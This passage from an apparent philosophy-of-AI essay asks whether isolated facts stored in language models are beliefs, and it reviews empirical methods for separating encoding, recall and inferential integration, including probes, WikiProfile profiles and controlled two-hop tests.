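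Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". First, the network's inputs and outputs have to be about something, which is easy to grant for sentences. Second, a single mechanism has to produce all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another all its answers about the Brandenburg Gate, which Davies calls causal systematicity. A network that had memorized a separate response to each sentence could give exactly the same answers but would fail this condition. We can find out which kind of network we have by interfering with it, because changing a shared mechanism will alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorized response will alter only that answer.

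Davies's remaining condition is that all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some property that leads them to the same mechanism. He thought that neural networks fail this condition, because a word like "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activity doesn't have to be identical. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and similar meanings get similar lists, which is enough for the model to process them in similar ways.

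Budding cites an experiment as preliminary evidence that real models meet the conditions. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in GPT-J, an early language model, to change single facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model's answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Other researchers later found that changes elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

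An isolated fact could pass all of Davies's tests. Causal systematicity requires a single mechanism behind the various ways of asking for the capital of Russia, but that mechanism might play no part in answering any other question. Passing the tests distinguishes an isolated fact from a set of unrelated memorized replies that all contain the word "Moscow", but it does not make the fact a belief. Budding acknowledges that states of tacit knowledge may not be beliefs, because we can use beliefs in a wider range of contexts, and leaves open whether these states count as knowledge. The word "tacit" may also mislead, since the model readily states the fact. Budding uses it to mean that an observer can't simply read the rule directly from the network.

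### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of belief into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act on what they represent. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Experimenters trained a probe to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. They then altered that activity as if a square had changed color, and the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. So the model's internal states carried information about the board and affected which moves it made.

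Goldstein and Levinstein consider several further conditions on representation, including Jerry Fodor's condition that a representation must affect behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. An isolated fact would probably not meet this condition. It carries information about Russia and produces an answer, but it doesn't lead to the conclusions that an ordinary reasoner would draw. Their evidence on this condition concerns how models handle games, arithmetic and geography, and a model could do well on all of these even if some of its facts were isolated. They suggest that when models do badly on tests, the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context, which would fit an isolated fact fairly well.

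A contribution to the philosophy of AI conference PhAI (2025) argues that neither probes nor interventions have found the kind of internal representation that a belief would require, though it treats this as a guide for further research. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) includes use by the model among its conditions for a belief-like state.

Dispositions to act are harder to establish. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Suppose a program books a hotel room in Moscow for a customer who wants to stay in the Russian capital, but books one in St. Petersburg for a customer who wants to stay in the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. The first booking fits the belief that Moscow is the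 capital of Russia, but the second doesn't if the program also believes that Dostoyevsky was Russian. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they survey allow language agents to have beliefs, but this doesn't tell us which of the agents' stored facts are beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein see some evidence of the right dispositions in coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their work and change the plan when it fails. But users set the goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what the model does. They sketch two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

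Neither reply helps much with an isolated fact. In the same conversation, a model can name the capital of Russia and then wrongly answer a question about Dostoyevsky's country, even though the right answer would have pleased the user more. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions to act.

### Can the stored fact respond to evidence?

Shanahan would deny that the isolated fact is a belief, because a bare model can't check any of its sentences against the world. His objection applies equally to facts the model does use in inference. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he doesn't assume that there are deep facts about what belief is. He reminds us how we use the word for human beings and warns against carrying it over to language models. If so, his view is hard to refute by pointing to something inside a model. A critic would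 have to show that the word has become useful for language models too.

Goldstein and Levinstein question the idea that a model trained on text has no contact with the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model's states. Many current models also take in images. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) were also unconvinced by the arguments they examined against language models having beliefs. But a model could learn about the world through text and still be unable to correct what it has learned, and this is the part of Shanahan's objection that matters most for stored facts.

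Helton argues that you are obliged to change a belief in the face of strong contrary evidence, and that you can't be obliged to do what you are unable to do. So anything you can't change in response to evidence is not one of your beliefs. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so it seems to follow that nothing stored in them is a belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. Given a few examples or a correction in the prompt, a model adjusts its later answers, and they cite work in which GPT-2 adjusted roughly as an ideal statistical reasoner would. They conclude that a model's temporary states could be beliefs even if the representations in its weights are not. This may support the claim that models have some beliefs, but it would make a stored fact, such as the one about Moscow, an unchanging representation that can guide inference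 without being a belief. Finetuning can change that representation, but developers decide when to finetune, and Helton's argument is about what the believer is able to do.

Helton's requirement is independent of Stich's. A model could combine a fact in its weights with everything else it has stored and still be unable to revise that fact in response to evidence. An isolated fact could also be easy to correct, if the correction only had to change the answer to one question.

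### From answering to believing

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue for model beliefs without first choosing a theory of belief. As Millière and Buckner present the argument, it starts from the fact that we say a chatbot answered our question, and mean it literally. We reliably recognize answers from people, so we have good initial reason to trust our judgment here. Answering a question presupposes beliefs about the subject and an intention to reply. So if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are also justified in saying that it has those beliefs and that intention.

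Taking ordinary talk about chatbots literally, as Cappelen and Dever do, seems to give the isolated fact the best chance of being a belief. The model answered "Moscow" when someone asked for the capital of Russia, so it presumably believes that Moscow is the capital. A skeptic can reply that we also say a calculator gave us the answer, without supposing that it has beliefs about arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever need some reason to take such talk literally for chatbots but not for calculators, and they would most naturally look for one in the variety of things a chatbot can do.

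An isolated fact lacks that variety. Their argument infers beliefs from answers by relying on holism, the idea that mental states come in networks and support one another. When a person answers one question correctly but misses every question that depends on it, we begin to say that they have only memorized the answer. If we follow ordinary practice, we should be willing to say the same about a model. So the argument seems strongest for facts that a model uses widely, and it is less clear that it covers the others.

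### Setting real belief aside

Some philosophers prefer to introduce a new word rather than redefine "belief". Schwitzgebel, for example, uses "belief\*", which doesn't require consciousness. He suggested that GPT-4 might believe\* that Paris is the capital of France, partly because it could use this to recommend other places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. If a model stored a fact about Moscow in isolation, it would answer questions about that fact just as consistently but wouldn't use it in other tasks like this.

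Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behavior as that of a system that believes it, whether or not it has a mind. For example, a model writing code will call different libraries depending on whether it quasi-believes that the program will run on Linux or on Windows. We can investigate which it quasi-believes without first deciding whether models have real beliefs.

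But switching to quasi-beliefs doesn't settle whether an isolated fact counts as one. Stich's account of integration doesn't mention consciousness, so we can restate premise 1 for quasi-beliefs and ask again how much integration they need. As with the models that tended to stop at the country, an interpreter may do better with a simpler description. "The model answers 'Moscow' when someone asks for the capital of Russia" gives us every correct prediction we would get from attributing the quasi-belief, and it doesn't lead us to expect a correct answer about Dostoyevsky's country.

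The table below applies each position to one case, a finetuned chatbot with no tools or camera that always names Moscow as the capital of Russia but never uses this fact in inference. Most of these authors did not discuss such a case, so the entries are what their views seem to imply.

| Position | Is the isolated fact a belief? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The numbered argument | No | It is not inferentially integrated |
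| Hofweber and colleagues | Possibly | Finetuning may have made truth its standard; the model would then be irrational |
| Flowerman | No, if belief has a norm | Models cannot have beliefs, integrated or not |
| Budding | Perhaps not, but it can be tacit knowledge | One mechanism may produce all the answers about Russia's capital |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Unsettled | The model may represent the fact without a stable disposition to act on it |
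| Shanahan | No | The model cannot check the fact against the world |
| Cappelen and Dever | Probably | Answering the question presupposes a belief |
| Schwitzgebel | In between | It has some of the dispositions of a belief\* and lacks others |
| Chalmers | A quasi-belief at most | It depends on whether the interpretation fits the model's behavior |

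## How can we tell whether a fact is in the model at all?

One wrong answer does not show that a fact is missing from a model. In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) asked several models 938 questions about Korean culture, first in Korean and then in English translation. HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model, answered 31.6% correctly in Korean but only 8.5% in English. Translating a question doesn't change a model's weights, so most of the facts it gave only in Korean were presumably still in the model. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 6.1% of the Korean questions to 44.9% of the English ones. When the model reasoned in writing first, it almost stopped refusing and got 15.3% of the English questions right.

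Finetuning can also make a model seem to know less than it does. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model further on one specialist subject cut its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 65.03% to 43.95%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly, which suggests that the model could still recognize answers it no longer produced. But the multiple-choice tests asked about different facts, so finetuning may still have erased some of the trivia.

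### Encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer the most thorough behavioral test so far. They ask about each fact in several ways, collect eight responses to each question, and have another model grade the responses. The grade for a question *q* is

g(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Responses that are only partly right, or that the grader can't assess, are left out of the grade. If a model gives three correct responses, one incorrect response and four that are left out, its grade is 3/4, or 0.75. It passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

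One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two tasks recreate the context in which this fact probably appeared in the model's training data. The model gets the band's Wikipedia article up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about who the bassist was. Four more questions come without the article. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in more casual wording. The other two are reversed and ask for the band, which is often harder for reasons a later section explains. Each of these four questions also has a multiple-choice version, making ten tasks per fact.

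A model *encodes* the fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that recreate the context. It *knows* the fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 on each of the four questions asked without the article.

One definition uses "some" because it is meant to test whether the information is in the weights, and the other uses "all" because it is meant to test whether the model knows the fact. A single success in the original context is good evidence that the information is in the weights, but a failure there can have an irrelevant cause. For example, a chatbot might continue the sentence sensibly without naming the bassist. Knowing a fact should mean being able to state it however someone asks. If one success were enough for knowledge, we would be close to the rule that Elga and Rayo declined to endorse, which implies that cyclists believe a right turn starts with steering left.

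Calderon and colleagues test encoding without written reasoning, which they call "thinking", because a model that reasons first might work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without it. They then use the results to sort facts into five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with the Love and Money fact and shows what share of all the facts tested fit that profile, for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for a large and a small version of Google's open model Gemma 3.

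| Profile | What the model would do | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails to name Paterson even with the article, and fails some of the four questions even after thinking | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson with the article, but fails some of the four questions even after thinking | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Names Paterson with the article and passes all four questions without thinking | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
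| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson with the article, but passes all four questions only after thinking | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails to name Paterson with the article, but passes all four questions after thinking | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last profile can occur because a model can sometimes work out a fact it never stored. It might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, put on new bands, and correctly conclude that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk.

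### What the profiles show

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models on it with and without thinking, collecting more than four million responses. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts, though they had encoded nearly all of the ones they missed. Facts on Wikipedia are relatively prominent, so the encoding figures would probably be lower for facts from more obscure sources.

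The recall figure also depends on how strict the test is, because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails even one of four questions. For 40 to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reversed questions. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, which still leaves about one in six that it couldn't reliably recall.

Making a model larger helps more with encoding than with recall. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall is also the main difficulty with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

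In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This is surprising at first, because a bassist's name can't be calculated. Thinking also made these models give the right answer more consistently, whereas merely trying a wider range of answers should have made their responses less consistent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. They acknowledge that inference could explain part of the pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

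*Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests two ways that thinking before answering could help a model recall a fact. First, the extra tokens give the network more computation before it has to answer, regardless of their content. The experimenters tested this by replacing the model's thinking with a dummy sequence. Second, the thinking tends to bring up facts on the same topic, which make the right answer easier to retrieve, much as going through the alphabet can help someone remember a name.

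### Could the model be guessing from the context?

The encoding tasks help the model a lot by giving it text from the article, typically about a hundred words. If that text made the answer obvious, a model could pass without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a model to select only answers that a reader could not easily guess from the preceding text. For example, a reader could not easily guess that the bassist of a Glasgow soul band was called Bobby Paterson. Dates and places are probably easier to guess than names.

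The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages and encoded only about 14% of the facts, so competent reading alone can't have been enough to get many of the answers from the passages. But a large model is also better at educated guessing, so this result doesn't show how many answers it could guess. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the passing grade rose from 0.5 to 0.99. A model choosing at random among plausible names would not choose the same right one eight times, although a confident educated guess might be that consistent.

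A better control would use similar passages about events after the model's training, where it could succeed only by guessing. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training text. The largest version correctly answered 80 to 83% of multiple-choice questions about material in that text, and about 44% of those about events it could not have read about. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the experimenters had removed every question about later events that any version of the model ever answered correctly without seeing the options. If anything, this makes it more striking that guessing from the options reached 44%. The encoding tasks in WikiProfile offer no options, so guessing should be much harder.

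Even if guessing played no part, another difficulty would remain. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that a model may store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. If so, completing an article and answering a question might depend on different weights. The title *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that a model that can't recall an encoded fact has stored it but can't reach it. The model might instead have a copy that works for completing articles and none that works for answering questions.

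### Scoring answers the model does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how a model scores possible answers, including ones it would never give. They collect candidate answers to a question and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

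The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would generate the answer or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks the pairs better than any score based on outputs.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, such as "BMW". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them got only three pairs right, because "BMW" came ahead of "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" came last. The "True" score got five right, and the probe got all eight.

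The full study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, though the gap was 57% for the Gemma model and 14% for the Llama model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

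This method can reveal information that no amount of ordinary questioning would. But recognizing a correct answer that the experimenter supplies is easier than recalling it, and a probe may rely on something other than the fact. In the Volvo example, a rule that preferred answers repeating a word from the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that this worry is realistic. In the usual setup, a model writes an answer and a probe judges whether it is right. Just ten features of the answer's visible text predicted this as well as the probes did, or better. They also asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model said yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance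 and 1 is perfect. But comparing how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" and toward "no" gave a score of 0.89. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but a strong bias toward "yes" hid it.

That experiment tested logic, so it does not refute the findings about stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with a similar output score, the probability the model gives to "True", and still found a gap. But their result would be more convincing with a control for the wording of the answers.

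### Supplying the first token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar hint by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, excluding one-token answers, which the hint would give away entirely. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In further tests on Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.

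These controls show that the model needs the *right* token, but the right token is also a clue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might well guess "Paris" if told that it starts with P. To test whether the models were only using the clue, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about host cities, and tried each question with both first tokens. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability beforehand. If the token were only a clue, the model should be equally confident continuing from "P" and from "L" when the answer is Paris. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

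So the models seem to recognize some correct beginnings that they would not have produced. But the effect is modest, and in at least a third of cases the wrong token led to the more confident answer. The method is good at locating where an answer goes wrong, which is often at the first token. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that a model has stored any particular fact.

They add that when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing, it found 77% of the answers that the first token had recovered, counting an answer as found if it appeared at least once in 16 attempts. They treat this as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding, but that criterion requires mostly correct responses in the original context and doesn't allow reasoning. One success in 16 could also be luck.

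### Training a model to recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to try to improve recall itself. A model makes many attempts at each question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The models had to answer directly, and the researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%.

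Training did not teach the models the facts in the test, so they had probably stored many of those facts already. Learning what kind of answer the grader wanted probably doesn't explain their scores, because ordinary finetuning on correct answers should teach that too, and it left Llama's score on the same test at 29%.

Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original model to see which of its errors training had repaired. Training repaired about half of the errors on questions where 9 to 16 of these answers were correct, and still repaired 6 to 13% where none were. The trained model's advantage also shrank as both models got more attempts, and by 256 attempts the original model could usually find the same answers. Training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers that it previously gave only rarely.

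This is good evidence that a model can hold facts it almost never states. It is weaker evidence about any single fact, because a model rewarded for correct answers may also get better at guessing. Failure to improve doesn't show that a fact is missing. On SimpleQA, a very hard set of questions on which the models started at 4 to 5% accuracy, training produced no consistent gain, perhaps because correct answers were too rare to reinforce. Yang and colleagues say that their count of correct samples doesn't prove that a fact is stored or absent.

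### Failed recall is not yet failed inference

A fact that a model can state only when completing the original article looks a little like Stich's rule of grammar, since it serves only one narrow purpose. But Stich's student couldn't state the rule even after thinking about it at length, whereas thinking lets these models recall about half of the facts they encode but can't recall directly. In that respect the model is more like Jack, who remembers his neighbor's name but can't always recall it when he tries.

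None of these methods tests whether a model can draw conclusions from a fact. If a model can't reliably name the capital of Russia, it will probably also fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country, but we can't tell from that failure whether it can combine facts. The same problem arises when a model can recall a fact only with thinking but has to answer the combined question directly. The facts worth testing for inferential integration are those the model recalls directly, which for GPT-5 are about 62% of the facts in WikiProfile. If the model fails to use one of these, poor recall is a much less likely explanation.

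## How can a test show that a known fact goes unused?

Researchers call the question about the capital of Dostoyevsky's country a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts linked by something the question doesn't name. That link, here Russia, is called the bridge entity. When a model recalls both facts and still gets the question wrong, the failure looks like non-integration, which means that the model has a fact but doesn't use it in inferences where it is relevant. But the wrong answer could have other causes, which a good test has to rule out.

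### Four explanations of a wrong answer

The model may fail because it lacks one of the two facts, cannot make this kind of inference with any facts, or misread the question. The failure is non-integration only if the model holds both facts, can make this kind of inference and understands the question, but still does not use the facts.

Experimenters use a control to test each rival explanation. In a premise check, they ask for each fact separately to see whether the model knows it. In an in-prompt control, they state both facts in the prompt and then ask the same two-hop question to see whether the model can make the inference. They also rephrase the question to see whether the failure depends on one wording. If a model passes the premise check and the in-prompt control but fails in every wording when it has to recall the facts from its weights, non-integration is the best remaining explanation.

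Stich's linguistics student went through much the same test. Reading the rule in a textbook was equivalent to the in-prompt control. After reading it, she drew the conclusion about Chomsky, so she had been able to make the inference all along.

Even inferences this simple need the in-prompt control, because Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found many models that would fail it. In seven short sentences, the prompt gave the birth years of three people, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked when someone in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights, and nearly all of them scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-weight Transformers, the standard design, did better, reaching about 50%. They lost most of this advantage when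 Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

The same models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the birth year they had to give, so they could find a fact in a short text. But they couldn't follow a single link from one fact to another. An experimenter who tested such models on birth years stored in their weights, using only a premise check, would have found that they knew the facts but answered wrongly, and might well have blamed non-integration. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any finetuning, so the result may not carry over to finetuned assistants.

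Adding a fact to the prompt is also inconclusive if the test doesn't check whether the model already knew it. In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave models financial calculations and had another model identify what knowledge each wrong answer lacked. They then added that knowledge to the prompt and asked again. If the model now succeeded, or got further before going wrong, they concluded that it had lacked the knowledge. But a model that had the knowledge and hadn't used it would improve in the same way. In one of their examples, a model calculated monthly loan payments with the annual interest rate of 6% instead of the monthly rate of 0.5%. It might have explained the difference correctly if asked.

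Their preliminary experiment also illustrates misreading. GPT-4o's cumulative rate of correct answers rose from 64.5% to 80.5% when the prompt listed the variables and their values, and to 92.5% when it added the formula. The values were already in the question, so the first gain probably came from help with reading it rather than from new financial knowledge. Wording also affected two-hop questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 12 of the 20 questions in one wording and 14 in another, so rephrasing alone fixed at least two of its failures.

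### Right answers without the inference

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may reach it by a shortcut that bypasses the inference. Dostoyevsky was born in Moscow, so many texts mention the two together, and a model could answer "Moscow" without using the intermediate step, Russia. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* reports cases where a model answered a two-hop question correctly but got one of the simpler questions behind it wrong.

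*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to exclude shortcuts with real facts. One of its examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could give that answer because Johansson's name often appears near the country's name in its training data. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

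To guard against associations of the first kind, Yang and colleagues dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' training data, which developers rarely publish. To guard against guessing, they asked each question again with the identifying details removed, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates or wrote out the year first.

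With these precautions, average scores were about a third of those on a comparable set of questions without them. Yang and colleagues also checked an influential earlier set of questions about celebrities against a public collection of training text. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, including every question that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country.

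The precautions may be too strict, however. A document that mentions both Johansson and the United States could let a model take a shortcut, but the model may still have worked out the answer from the year. The rule against guessing also removes only correct answers, so it can only lower a score. The sample is also unbalanced, since 4,484 of the 7,232 remaining questions ask who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a particular person was born. A model that is unusually bad with years would therefore score badly overall.

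Synthetic facts avoid much of this. If an experimenter invents a person and teaches a model the person's employer and the employer's home city, no text outside the experiment can link the person to the city. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, went further and trained a small model from scratch on only made-up symbols, so they knew every fact and combination it had seen. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used 100,000 invented people and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born. With that many possible friends, a model has little chance of guessing the right one.

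The drawback of synthetic facts is that the model doesn't learn them in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues note that finetuning can make a model invent more answers and use its knowledge less well. So a model might fail to combine synthetic facts because of how it learned them, yet readily use what it knows about Moscow. It seems best to use both methods and to trust a result more when they agree.

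### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter asks a model 200 two-hop questions, which it must answer without written reasoning. The premise check shows that the model knows both facts for 120 of the questions. The table gives the results for those 120.

| Condition | Correct answers | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The two-hop question alone | 42 | 35% |
| The same question with both facts in the prompt | 114 | 95% |
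| The same question with the identifying name removed | 6 | 5% |

The last row estimates guessing. The model gets 5% right without knowing whom the question is about, so 5% is the score to expect if it makes no use of the relevant facts. The middle row is the most the experimenter can reasonably expect, since the model makes some mistakes even with the facts in front of it. Integration, as a share of what is attainable, is then

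(direct accuracy − guessing) / (in-prompt accuracy − guessing) = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.33.

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that it uses its stored facts as well as it uses facts in the prompt. This model scores about a third. It correctly answers at least 72 of the 78 questions it failed when the facts are in the prompt, so an inability to make the inference can explain only a few of the failures. The score is a rough estimate because, with 120 questions, chance variation in the direct score alone gives a range of about 0.24 to 0.43.

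If the model also fails all 80 questions whose premises it doesn't know, its raw accuracy is 42 out of 200, or 21%. That figure combines failures to know the facts with failures to use them. A second model that knows both facts in only 60 cases, and answers 42 of those and no others correctly, would have the same raw accuracy. With the same rates of guessing and in-prompt success, its integration score would be (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 0.72. Most of the second model's errors come from missing facts, whereas the first model often fails to use facts it knows.

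The formula would be useless for most of Allen-Zhu's models, because their in-prompt accuracy is about equal to guessing and the experimenter would be dividing by almost zero. This is appropriate, since a model that can't make an inference when the facts are in its prompt provides no evidence about whether its stored facts are available for that inference.

### The compositionality gap

The practice of scoring a model only on questions whose premises it knows goes back to Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both of the simpler questions correctly. In the worked example it is 78 out of 120, or 65%. Press and colleagues found a gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The celebrity questions later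 turned out to be very open to shortcuts.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has about 400 times as many weights, but most of the improvement came at smaller sizes. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

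These gaps measure non-integration only indirectly. One of the four tasks was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, and another was to add 100 to a number and double the result. Failing at that arithmetic has little to do with whether a stored fact is available for inference. The gap includes such failures, along with misread questions, because it has no in-prompt control. It also leaves out cases in which the model would have failed without a shortcut. When a small Llama model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick typically found no readable trace of the director's name inside the model. The model may have gone straight from the film to the year, but their method could also have missed the name.

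### Weaknesses that remain

Even with all the controls in place, the test covers only facts that pass the premise check, and these tend to be popular. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts from much-visited Wikipedia pages far more reliably than facts from obscure pages. Popular facts also appear in more documents and more varied contexts, which gives a model more chances to learn shortcuts and perhaps more practice in combining facts. A good integration score on facts about capitals and film stars may therefore not hold for facts about minor bassists.

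Testing each model only on facts it knows also makes models harder to compare, since a model that knows more will face a different and probably harder set of questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose premises every model knows. This makes the comparison fair but restricts the test to even more familiar facts.

Unreliable recall can also look like a failure to combine facts. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts nine times out of ten. If its lapses are independent, it recalls both only 81% of the time, so it would miss nearly a fifth of the questions even if it combined facts perfectly. The in-prompt control won't reveal this, because the prompt supplies the facts. Researchers can correct for it with a stricter premise check, asking for each fact several times in different wordings and keeping only those the model reliably gets right.

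A harder problem is that facts in a prompt are easier to combine than facts stored in the weights. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) points out that the network's attention layers, which let it draw on earlier parts of the text, can reach both facts in a prompt at once. With stored facts, the model has to work out the bridge entity and then retrieve a second fact about it before it answers. Success with the facts in the prompt therefore shows only that the model can make the inference in easy conditions, and the 95% in the worked example is a generous upper bound on how often it could do so from stored facts.

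This may not matter much for Stich's criterion, because if a model can't retrieve the second fact in time, the fact isn't available for that inference, whatever the reason. But it does matter for how we describe the model. A person who can multiply two numbers on paper but not in their head still believes that seven times eight is fifty-six, and a model that fails only when it must answer directly may similarly still believe the fact it didn't use.

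### Pairing knowledge checks with harder reasoning

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) applied the same idea to problems less artificial than two-hop questions by testing six models on clinical cases. In one case, a patient with severe kidney disease takes the diabetes drug metformin, and the model must decide whether the case entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the claim that the treatment will help her and protect her kidneys. In a paired knowledge check, the model must say whether her dose is contraindicated because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of a dangerous side effect.

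On average, the models got 91.8% of the knowledge checks right but only 25% of the main questions. On questions like the metformin one, which require checking a drug, a dose and a condition together, they averaged 4%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it.

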